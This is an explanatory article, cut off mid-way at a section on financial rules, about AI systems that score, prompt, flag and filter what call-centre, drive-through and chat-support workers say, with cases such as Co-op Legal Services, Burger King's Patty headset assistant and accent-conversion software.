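# AI systems that monitor what employees say at work

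## What counts as AI monitoring of workers' speech

AI monitoring of workers' speech uses software to capture and analyse what employees say or write on the job, so that an employer can assess, guide or block what they say. It is most common in call centres, chat-based customer support and regulated finance. Supervisors have listened in on telephone staff for decades, but software lets employers check more of what staff say and get results faster.

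Suppose a customer calls an electricity supplier to dispute a bill. Speech-recognition software transcribes the worker's voice from the headset and the customer's from the telephone line while they are still talking. Other programs process the text and the sound. If the supplier has bought software that changes accents, the customer hears an altered version of the worker's voice. When the customer says she cannot pay, a suggested payment plan appears on the worker's screen. When she mentions the ombudsman, the call is added to a list for a complaints manager to check. After she hangs up, a program compares the transcript with a list of things the supplier wants from every call, such as an identity check and a correct explanation of the charge, and gives the call a mark, such as 78 out of 100. The team manager sees the mark on a dashboard beside those of other workers, and in some workplaces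 the worker sees it too.

The suggestion on the screen is a live prompt, an instruction or suggestion shown or spoken to a worker during a conversation. Changing the voice is filtering, which means blocking or altering a worker's words or voice before the other party receives them. In a written chat, a filter might hold back a message that contains an insult. Putting the call on the complaints manager's list is flagging, or selecting a message or call for a human to review. The 78 comes from scoring, which means giving a conversation or a worker a mark against set criteria. The list of criteria is called the scorecard.

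Prompts and filters are useful only during the conversation. A prompt goes to the worker, who can usually see it and decide how to use it, while a filter changes what the customer receives. Flags go to a manager or specialist reviewer and can be raised during a call or days later. Scores mostly arrive afterwards, and the employer decides who sees them, so workers who are never shown their scores can't dispute them.

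Several of these functions often come in one product. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) examines several thousand pages of documentation from Genesys, a large vendor of call-centre software, along with material from its competitors. Some of the software assesses which phrases workers use and whether a conversation was positive or negative, and some sends workers instructions during the call on how to speak. Supervisors get live and longer-term reports on individual workers. Manuals and marketing show which features an employer could switch on, but Christl says it remains unclear how employers use these systems.

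The practice has also spread beyond phone calls. In 2026 Burger King announced a headset assistant called Patty. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Patty tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you". It also alerts staff during the shift when a soda fountain runs low, which doesn't involve anyone's speech. The courtesy tracking is speech monitoring, whether the result goes to the cashier, the manager or both.

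### Where the line runs

Speech monitoring is the capture and automated analysis of what workers say or write while working. It is real-time if the output of the analysis can affect a conversation that is still going on.

Call recording alone meets only half of the first definition. It captures speech, but the employer has only an archive unless software analyzes the recording. Keystroke logging usually fails the definition because it collects facts about a communication rather than its content. *The Electronic Supervisor*, a 1987 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, drew this distinction and called such facts "transactional" information. Typing speed and call length are transactional. Keystroke logging becomes speech monitoring if the employer runs the typed sentences through software that classifies them.

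*Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes two cases that fall on either side of OTA's distinction. A pharmacist's managers counted and timed her appointments, which is transactional monitoring, and then told her to be quicker with patients. College administrators read an adjunct professor's comments on students' personal essays, which is content monitoring. But if the administrators did all the reading themselves, even the second case lacks the automated analysis. The distinction is also useful to researchers. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) argue for separating the surveillance of workers' cognitive activity from the tracking of their bodies and movements, because researchers who merge the two may misdiagnose where strain comes from.

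A meeting note-taker is harder to classify because it captures and processes speech. As long as nobody uses it for evaluation, its output is about the meeting, recording who agreed to do what and by when. No participant gets a score or a prompt, and nothing goes to a reviewer. The distinction depends more on how the tool is used than on its technology. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a policy brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, also includes purpose in its definition of digital monitoring: the employer must be collecting or processing the information in order to influence and manage the people it comes from.

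Three cases put more pressure on these definitions.

Speech monitoring is real-time if its output arrives while the conversation is still open. A score that arrives ten minutes after the call is speech monitoring, but it is not real-time, because it cannot change what either person said. It may well change the worker's next call, but so would a talk with a supervisor the following morning. A live alert to a manager who can join the call is real-time monitoring, even if the worker's own screen shows nothing.

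Using an AI note-taker's transcripts in a later appraisal is speech monitoring after the fact. It differs from a supervisor playing back an old recording because the software has already determined which words the worker appears to have said and, if it writes summaries, which of them to keep. Social Europe's *AI Note-Takers at Work* (2026), by a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, warns that transcription errors can distort meaning, particularly for non-native speakers and people with speech impairments, and that others may repurpose a transcript once it exists. Its main example is Otter.ai, which can start recording from a synchronised calendar and also advertises sentiment analytics (software that classes words, and sometimes tone, as positive, neutral or negative). People may speak freely in a meeting that nobody is monitoring, then find months later that a manager has used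 the transcript as evidence, which requires no change to the software.

The last case is a tool that analyses only the customer's speech during a call. Suppose it classes the caller's words as calm or angry and shows the worker a coloured light. Strictly, this is not speech monitoring, because the tool never analyses the worker's words. It does work in real time, though, and any advice shown with the light is a live prompt. The tool becomes part of speech monitoring when the employer counts the caller's anger in the worker's score, because the score then covers the whole conversation. The worker is also held responsible for anger that something else, such as the bill, may have caused.

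### From listening in to checking every call

In 1987, monitoring of workers' speech by human listeners was usually called service observation. OTA defined it as listening in on conversations between employees and customers to evaluate the employees' courtesy or competence. Call-distribution equipment timed every call, while a supervisor listened in to judge quality. The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers squawk as bosses monitor their telephone 'manners'* (1987) describes a supervisor in a room next to the operators' hearing every word of a directory-assistance operator who did not know that anyone was listening. The supervisor evaluated the operators and discussed the results with them only after the calls were over.

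Some workplaces played a beep when a supervisor came on the line. Others kept the equipment silent, and OTA found one organisation that made supervisors wear their headsets all day so that staff could not guess when they were listening. A reservations agent at United Airlines knew that her supervisor checked whether she used key sales phrases, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What are the limits on electronic monitoring of workers' behavior?*, also from 1987. She did not know that the supervisor also heard her chat between calls until she faced discipline for swearing.

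Human supervisors could listen to only a sample of calls. Fernie and Metcalf (1998), in *(Not) Hanging on the Telephone*, studied a London office that collected parking fines by telephone. Its 27 agents took 400,000 calls a year with a target of 170 seconds per call, or almost 19,000 hours of talk. If the office's seven supervisors had done nothing but listen for 37.5 hours a week, with no holidays, they would have heard fewer than 14,000 hours a year. They also had other duties, so most calls went unheard.

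Even so, researchers of the time described the work in terms of total control. Fernie and Metcalf wrote of an "unstoppable telephonic conveyor belt", because the system put a new call through as soon as an agent was free. They compared the call centre to Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. The best-known phrase is the title of an article by Taylor and Bain (1999), *'An assembly line in the head'*, which Woodcock (2015) later built on in an ethnography of a call centre. The Panopticon comparison drew objections almost at once. In *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?*, Bain and Taylor (2000) used evidence from a telecommunications call centre to argue that workers resisted and that supervisors' power was far from perfect. Fernie and Metcalf's own paper offers some support for this, as it mentions agents who took a call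 and stayed silent until the caller gave up.

The live screens in those call centres showed how many calls were waiting and who was logged out, but not what anyone was saying. Once speech recognition became good and cheap enough, software could turn every call into text and search all of it, so monitoring was no longer limited to the calls a supervisor sampled. The Panopticon comparison fits this arrangement less well than the old one, because Bentham's design depends on doubt about whether anyone is looking. A worker whose employer runs every call through software knows she is being monitored, although she may still wonder whether a person will ever read the result. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers* (2021) notes that digital surveillance quickly produces more data than managers can take in, so companies rely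 on dashboards, automated alerts and, in some cases, automated responses.

Early speech analytics relied heavily on preset lists of words and phrases. The software did roughly what the United supervisor did by ear, but on every call. It could miss paraphrases, so a worker who asked "Was there something more you needed?" instead of the listed "Is there anything else I can help with?" could lose the point.

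Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let an employer write a criterion as an ordinary sentence, such as "the agent explained why the bill went up before offering a payment plan". The employer gives the model this criterion with the transcript, and the model returns a yes or no, or a mark, often with a short reason. Different wordings can earn the same credit, and a manager can add a criterion by typing it. The employer can also score things that no phrase list could catch, such as whether an explanation was clear, though two human supervisors might well have disagreed about them.

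Checking every conversation also changes the effects of mistakes. When supervisors sampled calls, a worker's rating depended partly on which few they happened to hear. Full coverage removes that element of luck, but a badly worded criterion, or software that mishears a particular accent, can now affect every call a worker takes. Three terms help describe such mistakes. A false positive is an innocent message or call that the system flags as a problem. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, so if a reviewer opens ten flagged calls and finds two real breaches, precision for those calls is only 20%. The base rate is the share of all monitored items that are real problems. When it is very low, even a fairly accurate system can flag more innocent conversations than real problems.

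### How common workplace monitoring is

Good figures exist for workplace monitoring in general. For speech monitoring they are much thinner.

The most useful US source is Hertel-Fernandez's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024), which uses a nationally representative YouGov survey of 1,273 workers from July 2024. In the survey, 68.5 percent of workers reported at least one form of electronic monitoring some or all of the time. The forms reported included cameras (44.6 percent), productivity tracking (36.8 percent) and location tracking (26.6 percent). Among those who regularly used a computer, tablet or smartphone for work, 52.1 percent said their employer monitored that use. Black workers reported some form of monitoring more often (82 percent) than Hispanic workers (73 percent) or White workers (65 percent), a gap that Hertel-Fernandez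 attributes to differences in occupation and industry. The numbers are more than two years old, but the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* still used them in March 2026.

In a California survey, the share of workers who reported monitoring depended heavily on the wording of the answer. *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, by Mac, Yelin and colleagues, draws on interviews conducted between November 2022 and May 2023 with 4,014 people aged 18 to 70. Among those who had worked in the past week or month, about 38 percent agreed that the person or business they worked for kept track of how quickly they worked, but only 15 percent agreed strongly.

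The European Union has the largest survey of workplace monitoring and the figure that comes closest to measuring the monitoring of speech. The Joint Research Centre questioned 70,316 people across all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025, and found that 37 percent of workers had their working hours digitally monitored and 36 percent had their entry and exit monitored. *The Algorithmic Workplace* (Social Europe, 2025), by researchers behind the survey, reports that 12 percent have an employer who monitors their calls or emails. That figure does not isolate AI monitoring of speech, because it includes employers who log the length of calls as well as those who run every sentence through a language model.

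Monitoring rates are far higher in some parts of the labour market. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) reports on a survey by two EU agencies, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, of people who do professional work remotely through online platforms. Two-thirds of the participants had their communications monitored, and half had their screens monitored. They are a small and unusual group, so their answers are weak evidence about ordinary offices. For call centres, a UK survey from November 2025 is more relevant.

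All of these figures record what workers believe. Hertel-Fernandez points out that workers can be wrong in either direction, since US employers in most settings need not disclose monitoring, and some workers assume that tools are in place when they are not. Speech analysis is probably harder to notice than a camera on the wall. A worker who hears that a call "may be recorded" isn't told what happens to the recording, so the 12 percent could well be too low for monitoring of calls and emails as a whole, but too high for software that assesses workers' words.

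## How AI scores and steers spoken customer service

Call-centre workers face far more speech monitoring than the figures for the general workforce suggest. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) describes a survey of UK call centres in telecoms and finance in which 81.3 percent of participants had their voices recorded all the time. In most cases the employer also used sentiment analysis. A chain of programs turns speech into a score or a live prompt. Some finish in milliseconds, but others have to wait until someone stops talking or the call ends, and these waits determine what an employer can do during the call.

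### From sound to score

The phone system turns each voice into digital sound and sends it in short packets, often 20 milliseconds long, and the monitoring software receives a copy. Traditional phone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the hiss that separates an "s" from an "f". As a result, the software often receives worse sound than a microphone in the room would pick up.

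The software then has to work out who said what. In most call centres this is easy, because the worker's headset and the customer's line arrive as separate channels. When several voices share one microphone, a program has to tell them apart by their sound, a process called diarisation. The program usually needs a second or more of speech and does badly when people talk over each other. A mistake can attribute a customer's swearing to the worker in the transcript.

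During a call, speech-recognition software produces a provisional transcript within a few hundred milliseconds and corrects it as more words come in, so "fifteen" may change to "fifty" a moment later. It settles the wording once the speaker pauses. After the call, the software can process the whole recording at once and use later words to interpret earlier ones, which usually gives a better transcript. Live prompts therefore often rely on a rougher transcript than scores do. Recognition also works better for some accents than for others, which a later section covers.

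Other programs measure the sound itself. Silence is the easiest to measure, because the software just counts the seconds in which neither channel carries speech. It records an interruption when both channels carry speech for longer than some limit, such as half a second. Pace is the number of words divided by the time, so 45 words in 15 seconds is 180 words a minute. Pitch is how fast the vocal cords vibrate. Software can estimate it from a few hundredths of a second of sound, but the estimate means little until there is enough speech to establish the worker's normal pitch. None of these measurements shows why something happened. Twenty seconds of silence could mean that the worker is lost or that the billing system is slow to load. The section after next covers the harder question of whether pitch and pace reveal what someone feels.

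The employer can then check the words and measurements against the scorecard, using either a keyword rule, which looks for listed phrases, or a language model to answer each item. A final program either multiplies each answer by its weight and adds up the results, or compares the answers with a limit and sends a prompt or an alert when they cross it.

The delays below are rough figures for common systems, and a slow network or a busy server adds to them.

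| Step | Delay it adds | What it makes possible during the call |
|---|---|---|
| Audio capture | Under 0.1 seconds | Recording, or altering the voice |
| Speaker separation | Almost none with two channels; a second or more with one | Telling the worker's words from the customer's |
| Speech-to-text | 0.2 to 1 second | A running transcript |
| Silence and interruption | As long as the limit the employer sets | A cue to speak, or to let the customer finish |
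| Pace and pitch | 10 to 30 seconds of speech | A cue to slow down or sound livelier |
| Keyword rule | A few milliseconds | A prompt or alert triggered by a phrase |
| Language model | About a second for one short question; longer for a full scorecard | A prompt that depends on context |
| Weighting | A few milliseconds | A provisional score; the final one has to wait for the call to end |

A prompt based on what a customer has just said takes perhaps one to three seconds in total to appear. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009), which compared ten languages, found that people typically start their reply only about a fifth of a second after the other person stops. The worker has therefore usually begun to answer before the prompt arrives, and has to read it while talking. Prompts work better for things that can wait, such as an offer to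 make later in the call.

Omissions are harder for the software to catch than mistakes. It can react as soon as a worker uses a banned phrase, but a worker who hasn't yet explained the cancellation terms may still do so. The software therefore needs a deadline for each required statement, such as "before the customer agrees to the contract". For a closing question, the only deadline is the end of the call.

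Alerting a supervisor allows more kinds of intervention than showing a message on the worker's screen. Call-centre systems commonly let a supervisor listen to the call, speak to the worker without the customer hearing, or join the conversation. But a supervisor can only do this when not busy with something else. If thirty workers share one supervisor and three alerts arrive together, two of those calls will probably end before the supervisor looks at them.

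### One call and four possible marks

Suppose a customer rings Northgate Energy, an invented supplier, because her bill has doubled. The worker answers, "Morning, you're through to Northgate Energy, I'm Priya." The customer says the bill came the same week she lost her job. Priya says, "Oh no, what awful timing," and asks for her postcode. The customer has just moved and can't remember it. Priya tells her not to worry, reads out the balance, and explains that her fixed deal ran out in March and she has been paying the higher standard rate since. She offers to spread the debt over six months, and the customer agrees. Before they hang up, Priya asks, "Is there anything else I can help with?"

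Northgate's scorecard has five items with weights that add up to 100. The table lists the phrases a keyword rule might search for, and the marks that the rule and a language model would probably give.

| Scorecard item | Weight | Phrases in the keyword rule | Keyword rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the company's name and her own | 10 | "you're through to" | Pass | Pass |
| Checks identity before discussing the account | 30 | "postcode", "date of birth" | Pass | Fail |
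| Explains the charge before offering a plan | 30 | "tariff", "price change" | Fail | Pass |
| Acknowledges the customer's difficulty | 15 | "sorry", "I understand" | Fail | Pass |
| Offers further help at the end | 15 | "anything else" | Pass | Pass |
| Total | 100 | | 55 | 70 |

The keyword rule gives Priya credit for an identity check she never completed, because she said "postcode". It also marks her down for a good explanation that didn't include the word "tariff". Northgate could add "awful" to the list of sympathetic phrases, but then a worker who complained about the awful weather would also get the points. The language model does better on all three disputed items because it can consider the customer's replies and the order of events.

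The total also depends on how the item results are combined. The usual formula is 100 times the weight of the items passed, divided by the weight of all the items that apply. Many employers add a rule that failing a critical item, such as the identity check, reduces the score to zero. With that rule, the language model's score of 70 becomes 0, while the keyword rule's 55 doesn't change.

Suppose the customer had typed her account number and date of birth into an automated menu before Priya picked up. The transcript wouldn't show this, so the language model's "fail" would be wrong even though it fits the transcript. If Northgate's software also gave the model the menu record, the model could mark the item as not applicable. Priya earned all 70 points available on the remaining items, so her score would be 100. The same call could therefore earn 55, 70, 0 or 100, and a worker who sees only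 the number can't tell which of these choices produced it.

Live prompts would have helped Priya with some problems more than others. If no one had checked the customer's identity, a prompt needed to appear in the second or so between "don't worry" and the balance. One that took two seconds would have arrived after she had disclosed it. It would be safer, and would need little AI, to keep an identity reminder on the screen from the start of the call until the check is complete, or to hide the balance until then.

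The instructions given to a language model typically include the scorecard, a definition of what counts as a pass, the cases where an item doesn't apply, and a request to quote the words that support each answer. Reviewers can use the quotation to find and check that part of the call, but the judgment can be wrong even when the quotation is accurate. A model may also answer the same borderline question differently on different runs, and replacing it with a newer version can change scores across a whole workforce even when nobody's work has changed.

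An employer can test the model by having supervisors mark a batch of calls and comparing their marks with the model's, but simple agreement can be misleading. If supervisors pass 95 percent of calls on the identity check, a program that passes every call will agree with them 95 percent of the time without ever catching a failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. Here the observed and chance agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is zero. An employer who reports only 95 percent agreement with human reviewers hasn't yet given any reason to trust the marks.

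### Co-op Legal Services

Co-op Legal Services, part of the British supermarket and funeral group Co-op, advises customers about wills, probate and estates. In October 2026 the Guardian reported a whistleblower's account of a system there that uses an OpenAI model to assess calls. According to Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, the system records and analyses conversations, assesses more than 50 aspects of them, and gives each call a percentage score. Managers use the pass and fail marks to analyse how employees perform.

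bdnews24.com's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), which also retells the Guardian's report, adds that the company introduced the system in the previous two months and that it covers dozens of staff. Many of their customers are recently bereaved. The company also uses the system partly to improve sales, which matters for how one reads the scorecard: a worker talking to a grieving customer may have to satisfy criteria about selling as well as about empathy and accuracy.

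The whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". A member of staff, also anonymous, said it created a sense of distrust and was different from "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes", because it covered every word. This complaint is more about coverage than accuracy, so a better model with fairer marks would still leave the worker monitored throughout every call.

Co-op Legal Services rejects the criticism. Rose quotes a spokesman as saying that AI lets the company review all customer conversations and so deliver consistently high standards, while giving staff more informed support and coaching. The spokesman also said that it helps the company meet its obligations to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales, and that human judgment remains central to every client relationship. The company has received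 no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and a recent staff survey contained no negative comments about it. The company also says the tool is "not a decision-maker", bdnews24.com reports.

There is little public evidence of how staff feel. The criticism comes from anonymous sources through one newspaper. The lack of formal grievances in the first two months is weak evidence that staff are content, since a worker would have to complain by name about a system her managers had just introduced. The company's statement that the tool makes no decisions is compatible with the whistleblower's account, because the tool still influences a manager's decision if she relies on its marks to judge who needs coaching or who is underperforming.

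Neither account describes live prompts. As reported, the system scores conversations after they end and sends the results to managers. Staff presumably learn some of the results through coaching, but it is unclear from either account whether they can see their own marks or the full list of criteria. This access matters because errors add up over a long list. If the model were right 98 percent of the time on each of 50 items, it would make one mistake per call on average. If those mistakes were independent, only about 36 percent of calls would have an entirely correct scorecard. The 98 percent figure is hypothetical, and the actual accuracy at Co-op Legal Services may be higher or lower.

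### Burger King's headset assistant

The courtesy check in Burger King's Patty is far simpler than a 50-item scorecard. As the company describes it, the check looks for a few stock phrases. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reports that the system can track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share this with managers. According to VICE's *Burger King Finds Exciting New Way to Annoy Employees*, the analysis runs from when a car pulls up until it leaves, and managers can then ask for a "friendliness score" for a particular shift or location. Patty runs on an OpenAI voice model, but at least this part of its output resembles the phrase lists of early speech analytics, and would also miss a friendly "cheers, have a good one".

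Patty also does several jobs, which differ in who gets the output and when. It speaks to workers through their headsets during the shift. They can ask it how to make a menu item, and it can suggest extra items to sell, according to RED FM's *Burger King to roll out AI assistant “Patty”* (2026). A suggestion that comes while a customer is ordering is a live prompt. The courtesy figures go to managers. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes the software transcribing and analysing speech as it happens, but a score for a shift can't change an order that is already over. None of this coverage describes Patty telling a cashier to say "please" during an order.

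Franchise owners may also be monitoring restaurants through the wider platform, BK Assistant. PYMNTS's *Burger King AI Assistant Frees Managers From Back-Office Tasks* reports that Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, told an interviewer the platform gives owners with many restaurants "one digital command center" for finding those with problems in real time. It also reports his remark that the tool will do some "listening" to help managers make sure staff are friendly.

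Burger King told the Associated Press that the keywords are "one of many signals" about service and that the aim is coaching. Fisher (2026), in *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru*, adds that the company says it pools the results by team and doesn't intend the technology to record conversations or assess individual employees. A score by shift or location fits that description. Some coverage, including Entrepreneur's, says that Patty rates employees, but the company's statements don't support a personal score.

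Pooling scores protects workers only if the pool is large enough. One person may take all the orders at a drive-through for most of an afternoon. The "team" score for those hours is then that person's score, and any manager with the rota can identify them. Burger King could prevent this by scoring only groups of at least, say, five order-takers, or by combining several weeks of results. The published statements don't mention a minimum.

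Fisher compares the project with tools already common in call centres, where badly tuned analytics have sometimes led to employees being rewarded for following rigid scripts rather than talking naturally. Drive-throughs also have engine noise, wind and a queue of cars. Burger King is also working on recognising tone, according to Grocery Gazette's *Burger King cooks up controversial AI chatbot to monitor ‘friendliness’ in stores*. That would address the objection that a bored "thank you" counts as much as a warm one, but the resulting judgment would be much harder to dispute than the crude count it replaced, which anyone can check.

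In February 2026 the pilot covered 500 US restaurants according to Durbin, and 550 according to RED FM. The company planned to make BK Assistant available to all its US restaurants by the end of the year and to bring Patty to many of its 380 Canadian restaurants at around the same time. By late November there was still no public count of how many had it. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), published on 24 November, lists Burger King among the chains using and testing such technology but does not say how many of its restaurants have it. It also says that some fast-food systems produce individual scores and rankings that can affect scheduling and discipline, but does not say that Burger King's is one of them.

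Even if Burger King completed the rollout, it would still be unclear how many cashiers have their courtesy counted. The end-of-year plan covers the whole platform, which mostly deals with recipes, stock and broken equipment. In February, Burger King said it was still exploring the use of Patty, the headset assistant, to improve customer service, so a restaurant could have Patty without the courtesy figures.

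### Prompts during the call

Call centres have used live prompts for years, and many of these deal with the content of the call. A lawsuit over Google's call-centre AI describes one such system. According to Outsource Accelerator, the complaint says that the same software identifies what a customer wants, guides the human agent in real time and transcribes the conversation for later analysis by the company. The plaintiff, who had called the phone company Verizon, says the software kept monitoring the call after a virtual agent had passed him to a person. LawSnap reports in *Is Your AI Phone System Wiretapping Your Customers?* that a California court has denied Google's motion to dismiss the wiretapping claims. That ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the allegations are true.

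Other prompts deal with how the worker sounds. The best-known product comes from Cogito, a company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Christl examines it among systems that automatically instruct workers on how to speak. Cogito's marketing presents these instructions as a way to "implement empathy at scale". Kevin Roose of The New York Times watched the product in use at the insurer MetLife for *A Machine May Not Take Your Job, but One Could Become Your Boss* (2019). A worker who talked too fast saw a speedometer icon, and one who sounded sleepy saw a coffee cup. A heart appeared when the software's analysis indicated a need for more empathy.

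Supervisors can also see the cues a worker gets during a call. Roose reported that the software added each worker's notifications to a set of statistics that a supervisor could review, and that it alerted the supervisor if the worker minimised the window. If only the worker could see the speedometer, she could treat it as advice and ignore it when a fast-talking customer was clearly happy to keep up. But when her supervisor can see how many speedometers she has received, ignoring one can count against her.

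Cues about manner also lag behind the behaviour they are supposed to correct. Suppose the software averages a worker's pace over the last 15 seconds and shows the speedometer when the average is above 180 words a minute. If she has been speaking at 200 and slows to 150 as soon as she sees it, the average takes another six seconds to fall to 180, because the window still contains her faster speech. The speedometer stays on the screen for those six seconds even though she has already slowed down. A shorter window would react faster but would also respond to every quick phrase.

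Prompts about a worker's manner are much harder for her to check than prompts about content. She can compare a suggested refund rule with the company's policy, but it is difficult to judge whether she sounds unsympathetic, particularly while she is trying to listen to someone. Manner prompts also assume that there is a right way to sound, but a slow, soft voice that suits a bereavement call may irritate a customer who wants a password reset. Later sections cover whether software can infer emotion from a voice and whether AI suggestions make workers more productive.

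### Changing the worker's accent

Accent-changing software alters the worker's voice before the customer hears it, rather than advising the worker. The program runs on the worker's computer between the microphone and the phone software. It breaks the incoming speech into very short slices, estimates which speech sounds the worker is making, and generates new audio with the same words in a different accent. Developers usually try to keep the pitch, rhythm and character of the original voice, so that the worker sounds like the same person with another accent.

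Accent software has to change a worker's speech with little delay. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telephone standards, recommends keeping the one-way delay on a call under 400 milliseconds, and the network uses up part of that. Accent software commonly aims for about 200, so it has to start producing a word before the worker has finished saying it. Many speakers of Indian English, for example, use nearly the same sound for "v" and "w". To turn that sound into a standard American one, the software has to choose between "vest" and "west" almost immediately, mostly from the words that came before. If it chooses wrongly, the customer clearly hears the wrong word, whereas the original accent might have left them unsure enough to ask.

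The main customers for accent-changing software are companies that use workers in places such as India and the Philippines to serve callers in rich English-speaking countries. Sanas, a Californian startup, is the best-known supplier. Krisp, which began with software that removes background noise, sells a competing product. In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that Teleperformance, the French company that is the world's largest call-centre operator, was using Sanas's software for workers in India and had invested $13 million in the startup. Teleperformance's deputy chief executive, Thomas Mackenbrock, said that the software made calls more intimate, raised customer satisfaction and shortened calls.

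Sanas's founders trace the idea for their accent-conversion software to a friend who left Stanford University, went home to Nicaragua and took a call-centre job, where customers abused him over his accent. The company argues that the software spares workers this treatment and reduces misunderstandings, and points out that its founders are immigrants. Indian call centres were training staff to "neutralise" their accents long before such software existed, and speaking naturally while a program converts the accent is arguably easier on workers than putting on a voice for a whole shift. Employers might also hire capable people whom they would once have turned away because of how they spoke.

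Critics object that the software treats the worker's voice, rather than the customer's prejudice, as the problem. In 2022 the news site SFGATE described Sanas in a headline as a startup that "wants to make the world sound whiter". The sociologist A. Aneesh, who worked in an Indian call centre while researching the book *Neutral Accent* (2015), told the Guardian in 2022 that the technology lets people avoid the social reality of dealing with another human being. If callers never hear an Indian accent from someone who solves their problem, they have less chance to get used to one. Customers may then treat a worker worse than before if they do hear the worker's natural voice, for example when the software fails.

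These arguments are partly about different people. The makers focus on a worker who has to get through today's calls, and software that reduces abuse would benefit her even if it did nothing about prejudice. Aneesh is concerned with what happens to everyone when companies hide the difference. The claims about satisfaction and shorter calls come largely from businesses that sell the software or have invested in it, so they deserve some caution. Much also depends on whether workers can turn the software off. An off switch doesn't give a worker much choice if her employer expects her to leave the software on, or if unaltered calls take longer and lower her score.

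The filter changes the worker's voice throughout the call, and the customer hears the result. It doesn't have to produce a report for a manager. The worker normally hears her own unconverted voice in the headset, so she may not notice when the software gets a word wrong. The effect on her score depends on whether the employer records the sound before or after the conversion. If the scoring software uses the original sound, it has to transcribe her original accent, which may cause extra errors. If it uses the converted sound, the transcript may be cleaner, but she can lose marks for a word she never said.

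## How AI screens written messages in chat support and regulated firms

Written conversations are easier to monitor than calls. The software starts with an exact transcript that shows who sent each message and when, so no worker is marked down because a program misheard their accent. It can also check what a worker has typed before the customer sees it.

### Scoring typed replies

Chat scoring usually covers tone, accuracy and policy. A language model can score tone and policy much as it does on calls, but to score accuracy it needs something to compare the reply with. Employers using Comm100's chat software set up a "review profile", a selection of reference documents and guidelines. According to Comm100's *How to Use AI Quality Assurance*, the software then gives each chat one score for accuracy and another for following the guidelines, with explanations. If a worker tells a customer that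 a refund takes five working days and the help article lists ten, the software marks the reply as wrong, even if the article is out of date and the worker is right.

These scores go to a manager first, when the chat is over and can no longer be changed. Comm100 says on its marketing page, *AI Quality Assurance*, that the software reviews every chat, removes reviewers' bias and lets managers override a score before sharing it. The override would fix the refund mistake if the manager looked at that chat. The claim about bias is weaker, because software that applies the same outdated article to everyone is still wrong.

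Microsoft sells a similar tool, the Quality Evaluation Agent, and says employers can write their own scorecards for it. The tool also writes coaching comments and gives supervisors ways to review the result. Microsoft says manual checks usually cover less than 5 percent of customer interactions.

### Checking a reply before it goes out

Some products assess a worker's draft in real time, as she writes it. In Freshworks' *Real-time quality coaching in customer service*, company engineer Anshuman Guha describes pop-up windows that show the worker a suggested change of tone, a grammar correction or a more relevant answer. They are meant to get her attention in less than a second.

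*Implementing Automated Tone Analysis and Coaching Interventions for Digital Messaging Agents*, a how-to guide on a developers' forum, describes one way to build such a check. A small program in the chat window sends a copy of the draft to a server, where a language model scores it on points such as clarity and required disclosures. If the score is below 3.5, the worker also gets a suggested rewrite. The guide is not evidence that any employer has built the system. Hiver, which sells customer-service software, advertises a similar check with criteria that the employer chooses.

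A check is a live prompt if the worker can ignore the suggestion and press send, and a filter if the send button stays disabled until the score is high enough. The same model and score can be used for either, but mistakes do more harm in a filter. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, but a bad block keeps the customer waiting while the worker rewords a correct answer to raise its score.

Software that checks drafts as workers type also monitors words that nobody receives. If a worker types "as I've already told you twice" and deletes it before sending, the customer never sees it, but the software has already processed it, and it may stay in a log if the employer keeps one. Phone calls have no equivalent, because call monitoring covers only what the worker says aloud.

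### Several chats at once

Chat workers often handle two or more customers at a time, which makes their speed hard to measure. Suppose Priya, the worker at the invented supplier Northgate Energy, moves to the chat team and has three chats open for the same ten minutes. She divides her time equally and never stops working. Each customer gets about three minutes and 20 seconds of her time and could see no sign of her for up to six minutes and 40 seconds. Google Cloud's *Quality AI basics* defines silence in a chat as time when neither the customer nor the worker typed, so each transcript could show several minutes of silence. Her average handling time would be ten minutes, three times as long as she spent working on each chat.

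An employer can correct for this by combining the time stamps from all her open chats, or by dividing the handling time by the number of chats open at once. Google's tool also reports how many conversations each worker handled in a period, which shows some of the work that the silence figure leaves out. Tone is harder to correct for. A worker may reply curtly in one chat because a customer in another is threatening self-harm, but a model that scores one transcript at a time can't take that into account. A supervisor watching all three chats live could see the reason and take over one of them.

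The best-documented real-time AI system in chat support prompts agents as they work. *Generative AI at Work*, a 2025 paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 support agents at a large business-software company, some of whom got an AI assistant. The assistant analysed each chat in progress and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore. The economists could measure how closely agents followed the suggestions, so the employer could in principle have judged agents by the same measure. A later section covers the assistant's effect on agents' output.

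### What financial rules require

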